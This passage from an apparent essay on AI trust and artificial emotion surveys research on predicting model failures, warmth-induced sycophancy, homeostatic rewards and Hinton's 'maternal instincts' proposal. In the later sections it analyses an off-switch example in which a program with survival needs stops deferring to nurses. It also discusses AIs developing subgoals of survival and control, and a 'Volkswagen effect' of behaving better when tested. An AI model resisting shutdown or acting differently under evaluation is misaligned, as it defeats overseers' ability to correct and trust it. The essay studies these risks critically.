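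The prediction is the same whether or not the computer really believes or wants anything. To show how little the method assumes, Dennett imagined a distant planet whose inhabitants are as unlike human beings as possible. If natural selection has shaped them, a visitor could learn what they need and what endangers them, and then predict much of what they do without assuming that they share any human hopes, pleasures or foibles.

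Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. On this view, as Bennett puts it in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the thermostat closes its switch because it perceives that the temperature is below 65 degrees, wants it to be 65, and thinks that closing the switch will bring this about. Bennett contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, prompted by different things it senses. It helps to say that the animal is looking for food, because a description of its physiology probably wouldn't reveal what all those movements have in common. A thermostat does one thing in one way, and anyone who knows its design can predict it equally well without mentioning beliefs. Since a thermostat is very predictable and has no feelings, a lack of feeling can't be enough to make a machine unpredictable.

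Dennett acknowledged that the intentional stance fails when a machine breaks down or has a design flaw, and when the person using the stance attributes the wrong knowledge or goals to the machine. For example, the hospital staff would wrongly expect their program to flag the old woman if they assumed its goal was to look after patients.

Prediction also becomes less precise as the machine becomes more capable than the person predicting it. A beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure she will lose, but she can't say which moves will beat her, because she would need the program's skill to find them. This matters little in chess, but if a capable machine had a badly chosen goal, people might foresee that it would achieve that goal and still not know what to guard against.

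### Where people expect a model to succeed

A machine's error rate can also be predictable without helping the user judge whether it is wrong in a particular case. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses in a city will burn down next year, but not which ones. Similarly, the hospital might know from its records that the program misjudges two patients in a hundred, but the nurse at the desk can't tell which patients those are.

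People predict how a machine will perform by generalising from the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, arithmetic and logic puzzles.

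For most random pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimates, since few people think that, for example, knowledge of a television comedy has much to do with arithmetic. When people did revise them, the pattern was regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, BERT could tell which was which about 81 per cent of the time. It also estimated that people were more likely to change their minds after seeing a wrong answer (probability 0.46) than a right one (0.32).

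These habits work fairly well for judging other people, but they fail with models. Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023, correctly identified a footballer's position after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical puzzle about the same team. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but answered wrongly when asked which of two people had clearly done wrong, one who had stabbed somebody in the heart or one who had taken away his son's games for skipping school. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

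As a result, a more capable model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The user sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, it gets a third of the questions wrong.

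To find out whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's estimated beliefs with the results of eight of them. For each question the score was

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's confidence that it will, and α sets how much the model's wrong answers count. They then averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. With α at 99, as might suit somebody seeking medical advice, the order reversed, and GPT-4 scored 0.379 to Alpaca's 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence where mistakes are costly.

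The reversal is very small, and it depends on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs for a sample of 500 pairs of questions. When α is 99, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubted that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. All eight models scored near 0.38, which means people would have given them roughly a 60 per cent chance on those questions. So the experiment is better evidence that people can't predict where a model will fail than that stronger models mislead them more.

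All these models are old, and newer ones would get many of the same questions right. Vafa and colleagues also expected habits to change as people learned more about what models can do. Still, the reason people misjudged Llama-2 probably applies to any system whose abilities aren't combined as they usually are in people. It has little to do with emotion. A person without emotions who had learned football in the ordinary way would not follow one set of swaps correctly and then fail at the next.

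Some kinds of surprise may come from states that work like emotions. An observer who had watched GPT-5.2 only in the simulated nuclear crises without a deadline would have thought it restrained, and would have badly misjudged its behaviour in the crises with one. That observer would have generalised from too narrow a set of situations, which is dangerous with people too.

### Reliance and goodwill

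Many people would hesitate to say they trusted a machine, even if they could predict it perfectly. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal action. The women can rely on him to behave, and they would be disappointed if he stopped, but he couldn't betray their trust because they never trusted him.

Annette Baier (1986) and Karen Jones (1996) both held that trust involves goodwill. On Jones's account, to trust someone is to be confident of her goodwill and competence in some area, and to expect that she will be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on" her. A friend fits this description if he keeps your secret because he cares about you, rather than only to stay out of trouble. Other philosophers emphasize obligation. They think that we expect people we trust to do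 what they ought to, and that we are entitled to blame them if they don't.

Ryan argues that people can rely on AI but not trust it. He thinks those who define trust as just a prediction based on someone's record are describing reliance. He accepts that a machine can be competent, and that people can have confidence in it and be vulnerable to what it does. But he argues that it can't be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, because it has no conscious feelings, and that it can't be responsible for what it does. He was criticising a European Commission expert group that had proposed in 2019 that AI technology itself could be trustworthy.

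The part of this argument about feelings depends on what it means to be moved. Suppose an assistant checks its answer more carefully when a father mentions that he will use it to decide how much medicine to give his baby. It has responded in his favour to the fact that he is counting on it. Ryan would say that this response is pre-programmed and not felt. "Pre-programmed" describes language models poorly, since their developers train them without writing out each response. Ryan may well be right that the response is not felt, and many people would feel that something was missing if they didn't matter to the machine at all.

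But goodwill also has a practical value, because it helps people trust one another in situations they haven't planned for. A woman who leaves her child with a friend for the evening expects the friend to care about the child and cope with whatever comes up, so she doesn't list everything that might happen. A record of good performance shows only how somebody behaved in past situations. The sexist employer behaves well for as long as he expects to be caught if he doesn't, and a machine that behaved well only when its developers were testing it would be reliable in the same limited way. If researchers could show that a machine went on serving people's interests in unfamiliar situations and when nobody was checking, the machine would provide much of what people want from goodwill, whether or not it felt any.

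For many jobs, people can rely on a machine without expecting goodwill from it, as they do with a blood-pressure monitor. Ryan cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observes that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable something is, but needn't agree about whom to trust. In a hospital, this counts in favour of relying on a program rather than trusting it, because the staff can settle their disagreements about it by looking at its results.

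Mark Coeckelbergh suggests that people may have "quasi-trust" in machines that seem like social beings, even if the machines don't meet philosophers' conditions for trust. He is probably right about how people behave. Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced and may deceive people about what the machine can do. That is a good reason to be careful about giving machines friendly voices, but people's confidence is misplaced in the practical sense only if the machine does worse than they expect.

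### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, the Oxford philosopher Véliz (2021) argues that a machine without feelings can't be responsible for anything. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no conscious experience. Véliz imagines a zombie that gives to charity, insults people and betrays its friends just as humans do, without ever feeling guilt, empathy or pain. Suppose it is standing on a woman's foot, and it moves when she asks it to because it is hurting her. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks algorithms are like zombies in the tasks they perform. They may have a list of priorities with numbers attached, but "entities that do not feel cannot value", so they can't act for moral reasons.

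Véliz doesn't require people to have felt the same pain they are responding to. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because some experience of pleasure and pain is enough. This makes the requirement easier to meet but harder to justify. A man born unable to feel physical pain can understand why he should get off somebody's foot. Véliz could answer that he has suffered in other ways. But if such distant experience is enough, she needs to explain why very detailed indirect knowledge of pain could never be enough.

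She also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it differently. Chatbots now change their answers when users argue with them, so as a description of behaviour this is out of date. (They may also give way to bad arguments, which suits her view rather better.)

Véliz considers the objection that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. She replies that a machine can only follow instructions that stand in for morality. A machine told not to make anybody cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and its designers would have to keep adding exceptions. That is a fair criticism of written rules, but a system that learns from examples doesn't need a separate rule for vaccinations. She also argues that if people blame machines, those who design, buy and supervise them will escape blame. Locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, since it doesn't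 value its freedom. This is an excellent reason not to treat a machine as the culprit, because a fine gives a company, but not a robot, a reason to be more careful next time. It doesn't show that a machine couldn't be a moral agent.

### Who answers for the machine?

People already seem to trust things that have no feelings. A patient may trust a hospital, and feel betrayed if it covers up a mistake, although only the people in it can feel anything. Some philosophers think an organisation can itself have commitments to people, while others think trusting a hospital just means trusting everyone who works there. Ryan doesn't take a side, but says that on either view people who use eBay trust the company or its employees, and merely rely on its website and algorithms.

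The disagreement matters more than he acknowledges. If an organisation can be trusted in its own right, then trust doesn't require conscious feeling, and the difference between the hospital and its program must be that only the hospital can answer for what it does. It can explain its actions to an inquiry, pay compensation and change its procedures. The widow of the man who died in the queue could get all of these from the hospital, but none directly from the program.

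Andreas Matthias argues that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for its actions. Ryan replies that a company shouldn't escape responsibility for a product by saying that it is unpredictable. If a self-driving car crashed because of a fault in its decision-making, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to excuse itself by saying that the car was autonomous. Ryan is surely right, and if the threat of blame makes companies slower to release such products, the delay is justified.

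It may still be hard to say which company or person is responsible. The developer of the hospital program could tell the widow that the hospital chose to rank patients by their risk of dying. The hospital could say that its nurses were free to overrule the ranking, and the nurses could say that they had forty patients and no time to check. All three might be telling the truth. The widow needs someone to have accepted responsibility before the program went into use, and she would need this just as much if the program had feelings.

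### Irony, apologies and doubt

People also judge one another by how they talk, and a joke at one's own expense can be reassuring. If a doctor drops a tray of instruments and says "Well, that went beautifully", he trusts the nurse to know that he means the opposite. The joke shows her that he can see his own mistakes, and he knows she has understood him when she laughs.

Barbour (2025), in *Irony Machines*, argues that this gap between what people say and what they mean is part of every social relationship. He draws on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought that people can deal with each other only because they keep most of what goes on in their minds to themselves. He also quotes the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who writes that "trust is only possible in a state between knowing and not knowing". Han thinks that if people could see everything about one another, they would not need trust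 and would have control instead.

This may be true of friends, but people often want control over a machine. A hospital that could inspect every step of its program's reasoning wouldn't need to trust it, and should welcome that. A hospital that couldn't would have to trust the program, even if doing so was unwise. Irony would also make the program harder to inspect. Barbour discusses the critic Wayne Booth's observation that a reader can always wonder whether a text is ironic, and that more evidence from the text won't settle the question because it might be ironic too. If the program wrote "Send him home, what could possibly go wrong?" as a warning, a tired nurse might miss the irony and discharge the patient.

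A machine's apologies and self-mockery can mislead people about how it will behave in future. A colleague who is ashamed of a mistake will probably remember it and take more care, so her apology is some evidence about what she will do next. A chatbot can apologise charmingly and make the same mistake in the next conversation, because it may keep no record of the last one. Its apology is evidence of improvement only if something in the system has changed.

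Expressions of doubt can be more useful, as long as they accompany the answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose three assistants each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. Their user checks every answer that comes with a warning and always finds the error if there is one.

| How the assistant gives warnings | Warnings | Errors the user catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 20 |
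| On 30 answers chosen at random | 30 | 6 | 14 |
| On 30 answers that include 18 of the wrong ones | 30 | 18 | 2 |

The second and third assistants sound equally modest, and the user does the same amount of checking for both. The third is far more useful because it better identifies which of its answers are likely to be wrong, which is part of being well calibrated. An assistant that attached a warning to every answer would not help the user choose what to check, and a busy user would soon ignore the warnings.

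The figures also depend on the user taking the warnings seriously, and a joke might affect that. Vafa and colleagues found signs that people revise their opinion of a model more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one, which is useful if one error is a sign of others. A joke such as "Silly me, I never could count" might make people forgive the error and keep using the model for sums. To find out, researchers could give several groups the same answers, some right and some wrong, and vary only whether the assistant corrects itself plainly, apologises or makes fun of itself. They would need to record how often people accept its wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones, because asking people how much they trust the assistant would show only that they liked it.

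## Should developers build emotion into AI systems?

A chatbot's apology would be better evidence of improvement if its mistakes were in some sense bad for it. Several researchers want to build machines for which things can go badly, hoping these machines would take more care. Their proposals use different mechanisms, though people tend to lump them together as "giving AI feelings". Some would give a machine needs of its own, some would tie its condition to that of people, and some would make it care about people more than about itself.

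### Machines that can come to harm

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio's *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) begins by criticising engineers for defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Man and Damasio think an intelligent agent should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation", as living things do. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they propose using soft robotics to build a body that can be damaged, and deep learning to turn signals about the body's condition into behaviour that protects it.

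A machine like this would look after itself, but not necessarily anyone else. "Preventing antisocial robots" (Christov-Moore et al., 2023), which Man and Damasio co-wrote, argues that existing work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise and perform emotions without being affected by them, and so promotes sociopathic behaviour. It proposes making AI vulnerable and fully empathic, so that harm to others registers as harm to the machine. USC Dornsife, Damasio's college, adds that human sociopaths at least fear for themselves, whereas AI has no pain or fear of death to restrain it. But fear for oneself restrains people only when they expect to be caught, and it also gives them a reason to hide the evidence.

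### Homeostatic rewards

Engineers can express both ideas as rewards. A homeostatic reward pays a machine for bringing an internal variable closer to its set point, the value the variable ought to have. If D is the distance from the set point, the reward for each step is

r = β(D before − D after),

where β is a positive number that sets the scale. Suppose a robot's battery has a set point of 80 per cent and β is 1. Charging from 50 to 60 per cent reduces the distance from 30 to 20 and earns 10 points. Charging beyond 80 loses points, so the robot can have enough, unlike a machine that always wants more paper clips. (It might still hoard spare batteries to make sure of staying at 80.)

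To make one machine respond to another's needs, designers can add part of the partner's distance to its own:

D = D(self) + w × D(partner).

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested this in a simple game based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two simulated agents each have either high or low energy. An agent with high energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to low at each step, and then stays low until it gets food. Only one agent, the possessor, has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

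In this game D is about 0.05 for an agent with high energy and 3.00 for one with low energy, so a recovery is worth about 2.94 if β is 1. Suppose the possessor has high energy and its partner has low energy. Eating changes nothing on the next step. Passing gives the possessor a one in ten chance of dropping to low energy, an average loss of 0.29, so without coupling it does better to eat. With w at 0.5, the value Yoshida and Man chose, it also gains 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 from its partner's recovery, so it does better to pass, for a net gain of 1.18.

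They trained four versions of the possessor.

| Could it observe the partner's energy? | Were their states coupled? | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely pass food |
| Yes | No | Rarely pass food |
| No | Yes | Pass food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Yes | Yes | Pass food mostly when the partner needed it |

The uncoupled agents also failed to help in two larger worlds where agents could move. In one, a coupled agent fetched food for a partner too weak to move. Kadambi and colleagues cite the finding that such agents help only when their states are coupled, and suggest extending the mechanism to language models.

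The experiment supports this suggestion less than it seems to. The uncoupled possessor had no reward for helping, and Yoshida and Man point out that its best policy was always to eat. The result shows that a machine can detect another's need without having any reason to meet it, which is a fair criticism of systems that only recognise emotions. But it doesn't show that the reason has to come from shared distress, since the designers could have rewarded the possessor whenever its partner recovered. The possessor's own hunger competed with helping rather than encouraging it.

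### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in August 2025 that technology companies should give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects any intelligent agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control, so he doubts that people could dominate a machine smarter than they are. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother. According to *Entrepreneur*, he said he didn't know how to build such an instinct.

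Hinton has since told a conference in Toronto that AI should care more about people than about itself, and that only caring AI could protect people from rogue AI. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him calling the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". Yoshida and Man's possessor would not satisfy him, because when both agents are low, it gains 2.94 by eating and 1.47 by passing the food, so it feeds itself first. It would put its partner first only if w were greater than 1.

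In August 2026 he said that people might manage to make AI benevolent "because we're still in control" (Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*). In October, at a festival in Tenerife, he considered an AI that could rewrite its own code. He said a mother might long to sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he wants designers to make AI similarly unwilling to remove its caring drive.

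A machine that judges changes to itself by its present aims has a reason to keep those aims, which is a good answer to the worry that it would delete its kindness. But it would have the same reason to keep flawed aims. If its designers had accidentally made it care about people's comfort instead of their welfare, it would protect that mistake too.

Harrison Dupré objects in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that the maternal instinct may not exist, since many women's attachment to their babies often develops over time. This is a better objection to Hinton's phrase than to his plan, because engineers would have to train an AI to care in any case. A more important problem is that a baby has very limited control over its mother. It can get her to feed it, but it can't choose where they live. Hinton wrote on one of his slides in Toronto that the AI should want people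 to realise their "full but rather limited potential", and many adults would object to a machine deciding what that potential was.

IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) notes that nobody has demonstrated a reliable way to make a superintelligent machine care about people.

### Self-protection, favouritism and suffering

A machine with needs has a reason to resist being switched off. In the off-switch example, the hospital program's expected score was 4 points if it sent a patient home without asking and 8 if it let a nurse decide. The nurse refuses one time in five, by switching the program off. Suppose the program loses s points when she does so, because it needs to keep running. Asking is then worth 8 − 0.2s, which is less than 4 if s is more than 20. The program loses 20 points for a bad discharge, so it stops asking once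 it would lose more points from being switched off than from a bad discharge.

Designers could make s very small, but then the machine would hardly be vulnerable in Man and Damasio's sense. Leaving needs out would not avoid the problem completely either, because if Hinton is right about subgoals, a machine with any goal has some reason to stay switched on. Giving it a need to survive strengthens that reason, and only a stronger concern for people would outweigh it.

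Coupling also raises the question of whose distress should count. Yoshida and Man's possessor had only one partner, so it never had to choose. A household robot might have a coupling of 0.5 to its owner and 0.1 to a stranger. If it could reduce either the owner's distress by 2 points or the stranger's by 5, its reward would be 1 for helping the owner and 0.5 for helping the stranger. It would therefore help the owner, even though the stranger needs help more. A mother similarly loves her own child much more than the child next door.

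Equal weights would remove this bias but not the difficulty of detecting distress. In some of Yoshida and Man's simulations, the possessor had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression, which it learned to read from how its own expressions varied with its energy. This worked because both agents produced expressions in the same way. People don't all express distress the same way, let alone the way a machine does. A hospital program coupled to visible distress might favour patients who cried out and overlook an old woman whose son did all the talking.

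If a machine can suffer, there is also a moral objection to building it. In Yoshida and Man's open field, each agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being injured at each step while both could move, and training lasted 20 million steps. There is no reason to think that such small networks feel anything, but developers who used the same method to train a machine that could suffer might have to hurt it thousands of times. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued for a worldwide moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering. His argument is strongest against designs that aim at felt emotion, because a state that served the same function without being felt would cause no suffering, though nobody knows how to be sure that a state is not felt.

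Hinton has a particular reason to worry about making AI systems care more about people than about themselves and never want to change. He believes that some existing systems may already be conscious, and if they are, this would be a lot to impose on them.

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, raised a different objection in an August 2025 essay. He argued that developers should not build AI that seems conscious, whether or not it is, because many people would believe it was conscious, become attached to it and campaign for its rights. He wanted AI to be useful to people without presenting itself as a person. His objection applies to displays of emotion, so it doesn't rule out an internal signal that makes a machine more careful. If Suleyman is right, engineers should have the machine report such a signal as a plain warning rather than a plea.

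### What warmth costs

Developers have so far worked more on making AI sound caring than on making it care. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) measures how this affects a model's answers. The researchers took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies.

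The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of questions wrong, depending on the test. After warmth training, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The increase also depended on what else the user said.

| What the user's message contained | Average rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
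| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says that they are feeling down and that they think the earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. (The paper's summary gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but most of these averages are near or below the bottom of that range.)

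Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Apart from one drop in the smallest model, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Warm replies were shorter, but that accounted for less than half a point of the rise in errors.

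All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, especially if their developers trained them for accuracy at the same time. The experiment also changed how the models wrote without giving them a new motive. A doctor who cares about a patient will tell him he has misread the dose, even if the patient is already upset. So these results don't show that a machine that cared about people would mislead them.

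They do show that developers can't assume that training a model on the outward signs of care will make it really care. In human conversation, kindness often goes with tact and white lies, and a model that learns one may pick up the others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, such as skilled therapists. That seems sensible, though they have not tested it.

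### Mild emotions within limits

In their research survey *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) think that narrow tasks need no emotion and that adding it may do harm. In one study they cite, people found a robot more personable when it apologised and showed emotion during a joint task, but the task took significantly longer. But they think highly autonomous machines probably need some regulated form of emotion.

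They have in mind mild states that adjust decisions. Something like empathy might suppress a harmful action, and something like frustration might make a machine change its strategy after repeated failures. They would exclude rage and panic, tell users that the emotion is artificial, and let auditors inspect how it affects decisions. If a response exceeded its safety limits, a supervisor or an external control would turn off the part that produced it.

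Their own table of existing work suggests how far off this is. They rate the production of emotional language as mature, but safety governors, homeostatic drives and truthful self-reports of emotion as absent. (Yoshida and Man's agents perhaps deserve a slightly better rating than "absent" for homeostatic drives.)

The proposal suits a robot with a separate emotion module better than it suits a language model. Nobody added the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a separate module, so developers can't simply remove one. They could steer the model toward calm instead, but the results from Claude Mythos Preview suggest that a governor that reduced only unpleasant states might remove a useful restraint on the model's behavior. To set the limits, developers would have to measure what each state does in each kind of task, because a state's name doesn't reliably indicate its effects.

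### Penalties, monitoring and deferral

For most of what these emotions are supposed to do, engineers have a plainer substitute.

| Job | Emotional version | Substitute | Weakness of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid disasters | Fear | A penalty for danger | Designers must say what counts as a disaster |
| Abandon a hopeless method | Frustration | A limit on failed attempts | Someone must define failure |
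| Hesitate before lasting damage | Unease | A rule to get permission first | The rule covers only the actions it lists |
| Protect people's interests | Shared distress | Asking the people affected | They may be busy, mistaken or absent |

The two versions are not sharply distinct. Lipton's "intrinsic fear" is a penalty, but one that changed a machine's attention and caution over time would be close to functional fear. The substitutes have practical advantages. A hospital can read a rule, change a penalty and count how often the program asks for help, and none of these requires the program to want to survive. The steering of Mythos Preview also suggests that developers may be able to produce the hesitation without the distress.

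The best reason for preferring an emotion would be that it helped in situations no rule had covered. None of these experiments tests that. Hunger was the main problem in Yoshida and Man's worlds, and the agents trained on it from the start. A fairer comparison would train some agents with shared distress, others with a penalty for harming their partners, and others to ask before acting. All would then face a kind of harm absent from training, such as a partner who had enough food but was trapped. If only the agents with shared distress noticed and helped, that would be a good argument for building it in.

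Hinton would say that the substitutes work only while people can supervise the machine. Monitors can miss what a cleverer system is doing, and the system may persuade people not to use their veto. He also warns of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the company that cheated in its emissions tests, in which an AI detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. This problem is as serious for maternal instincts as it is for monitoring, because developers would have to test whether an AI really cared about people, and one that had only learned to look caring could pass.
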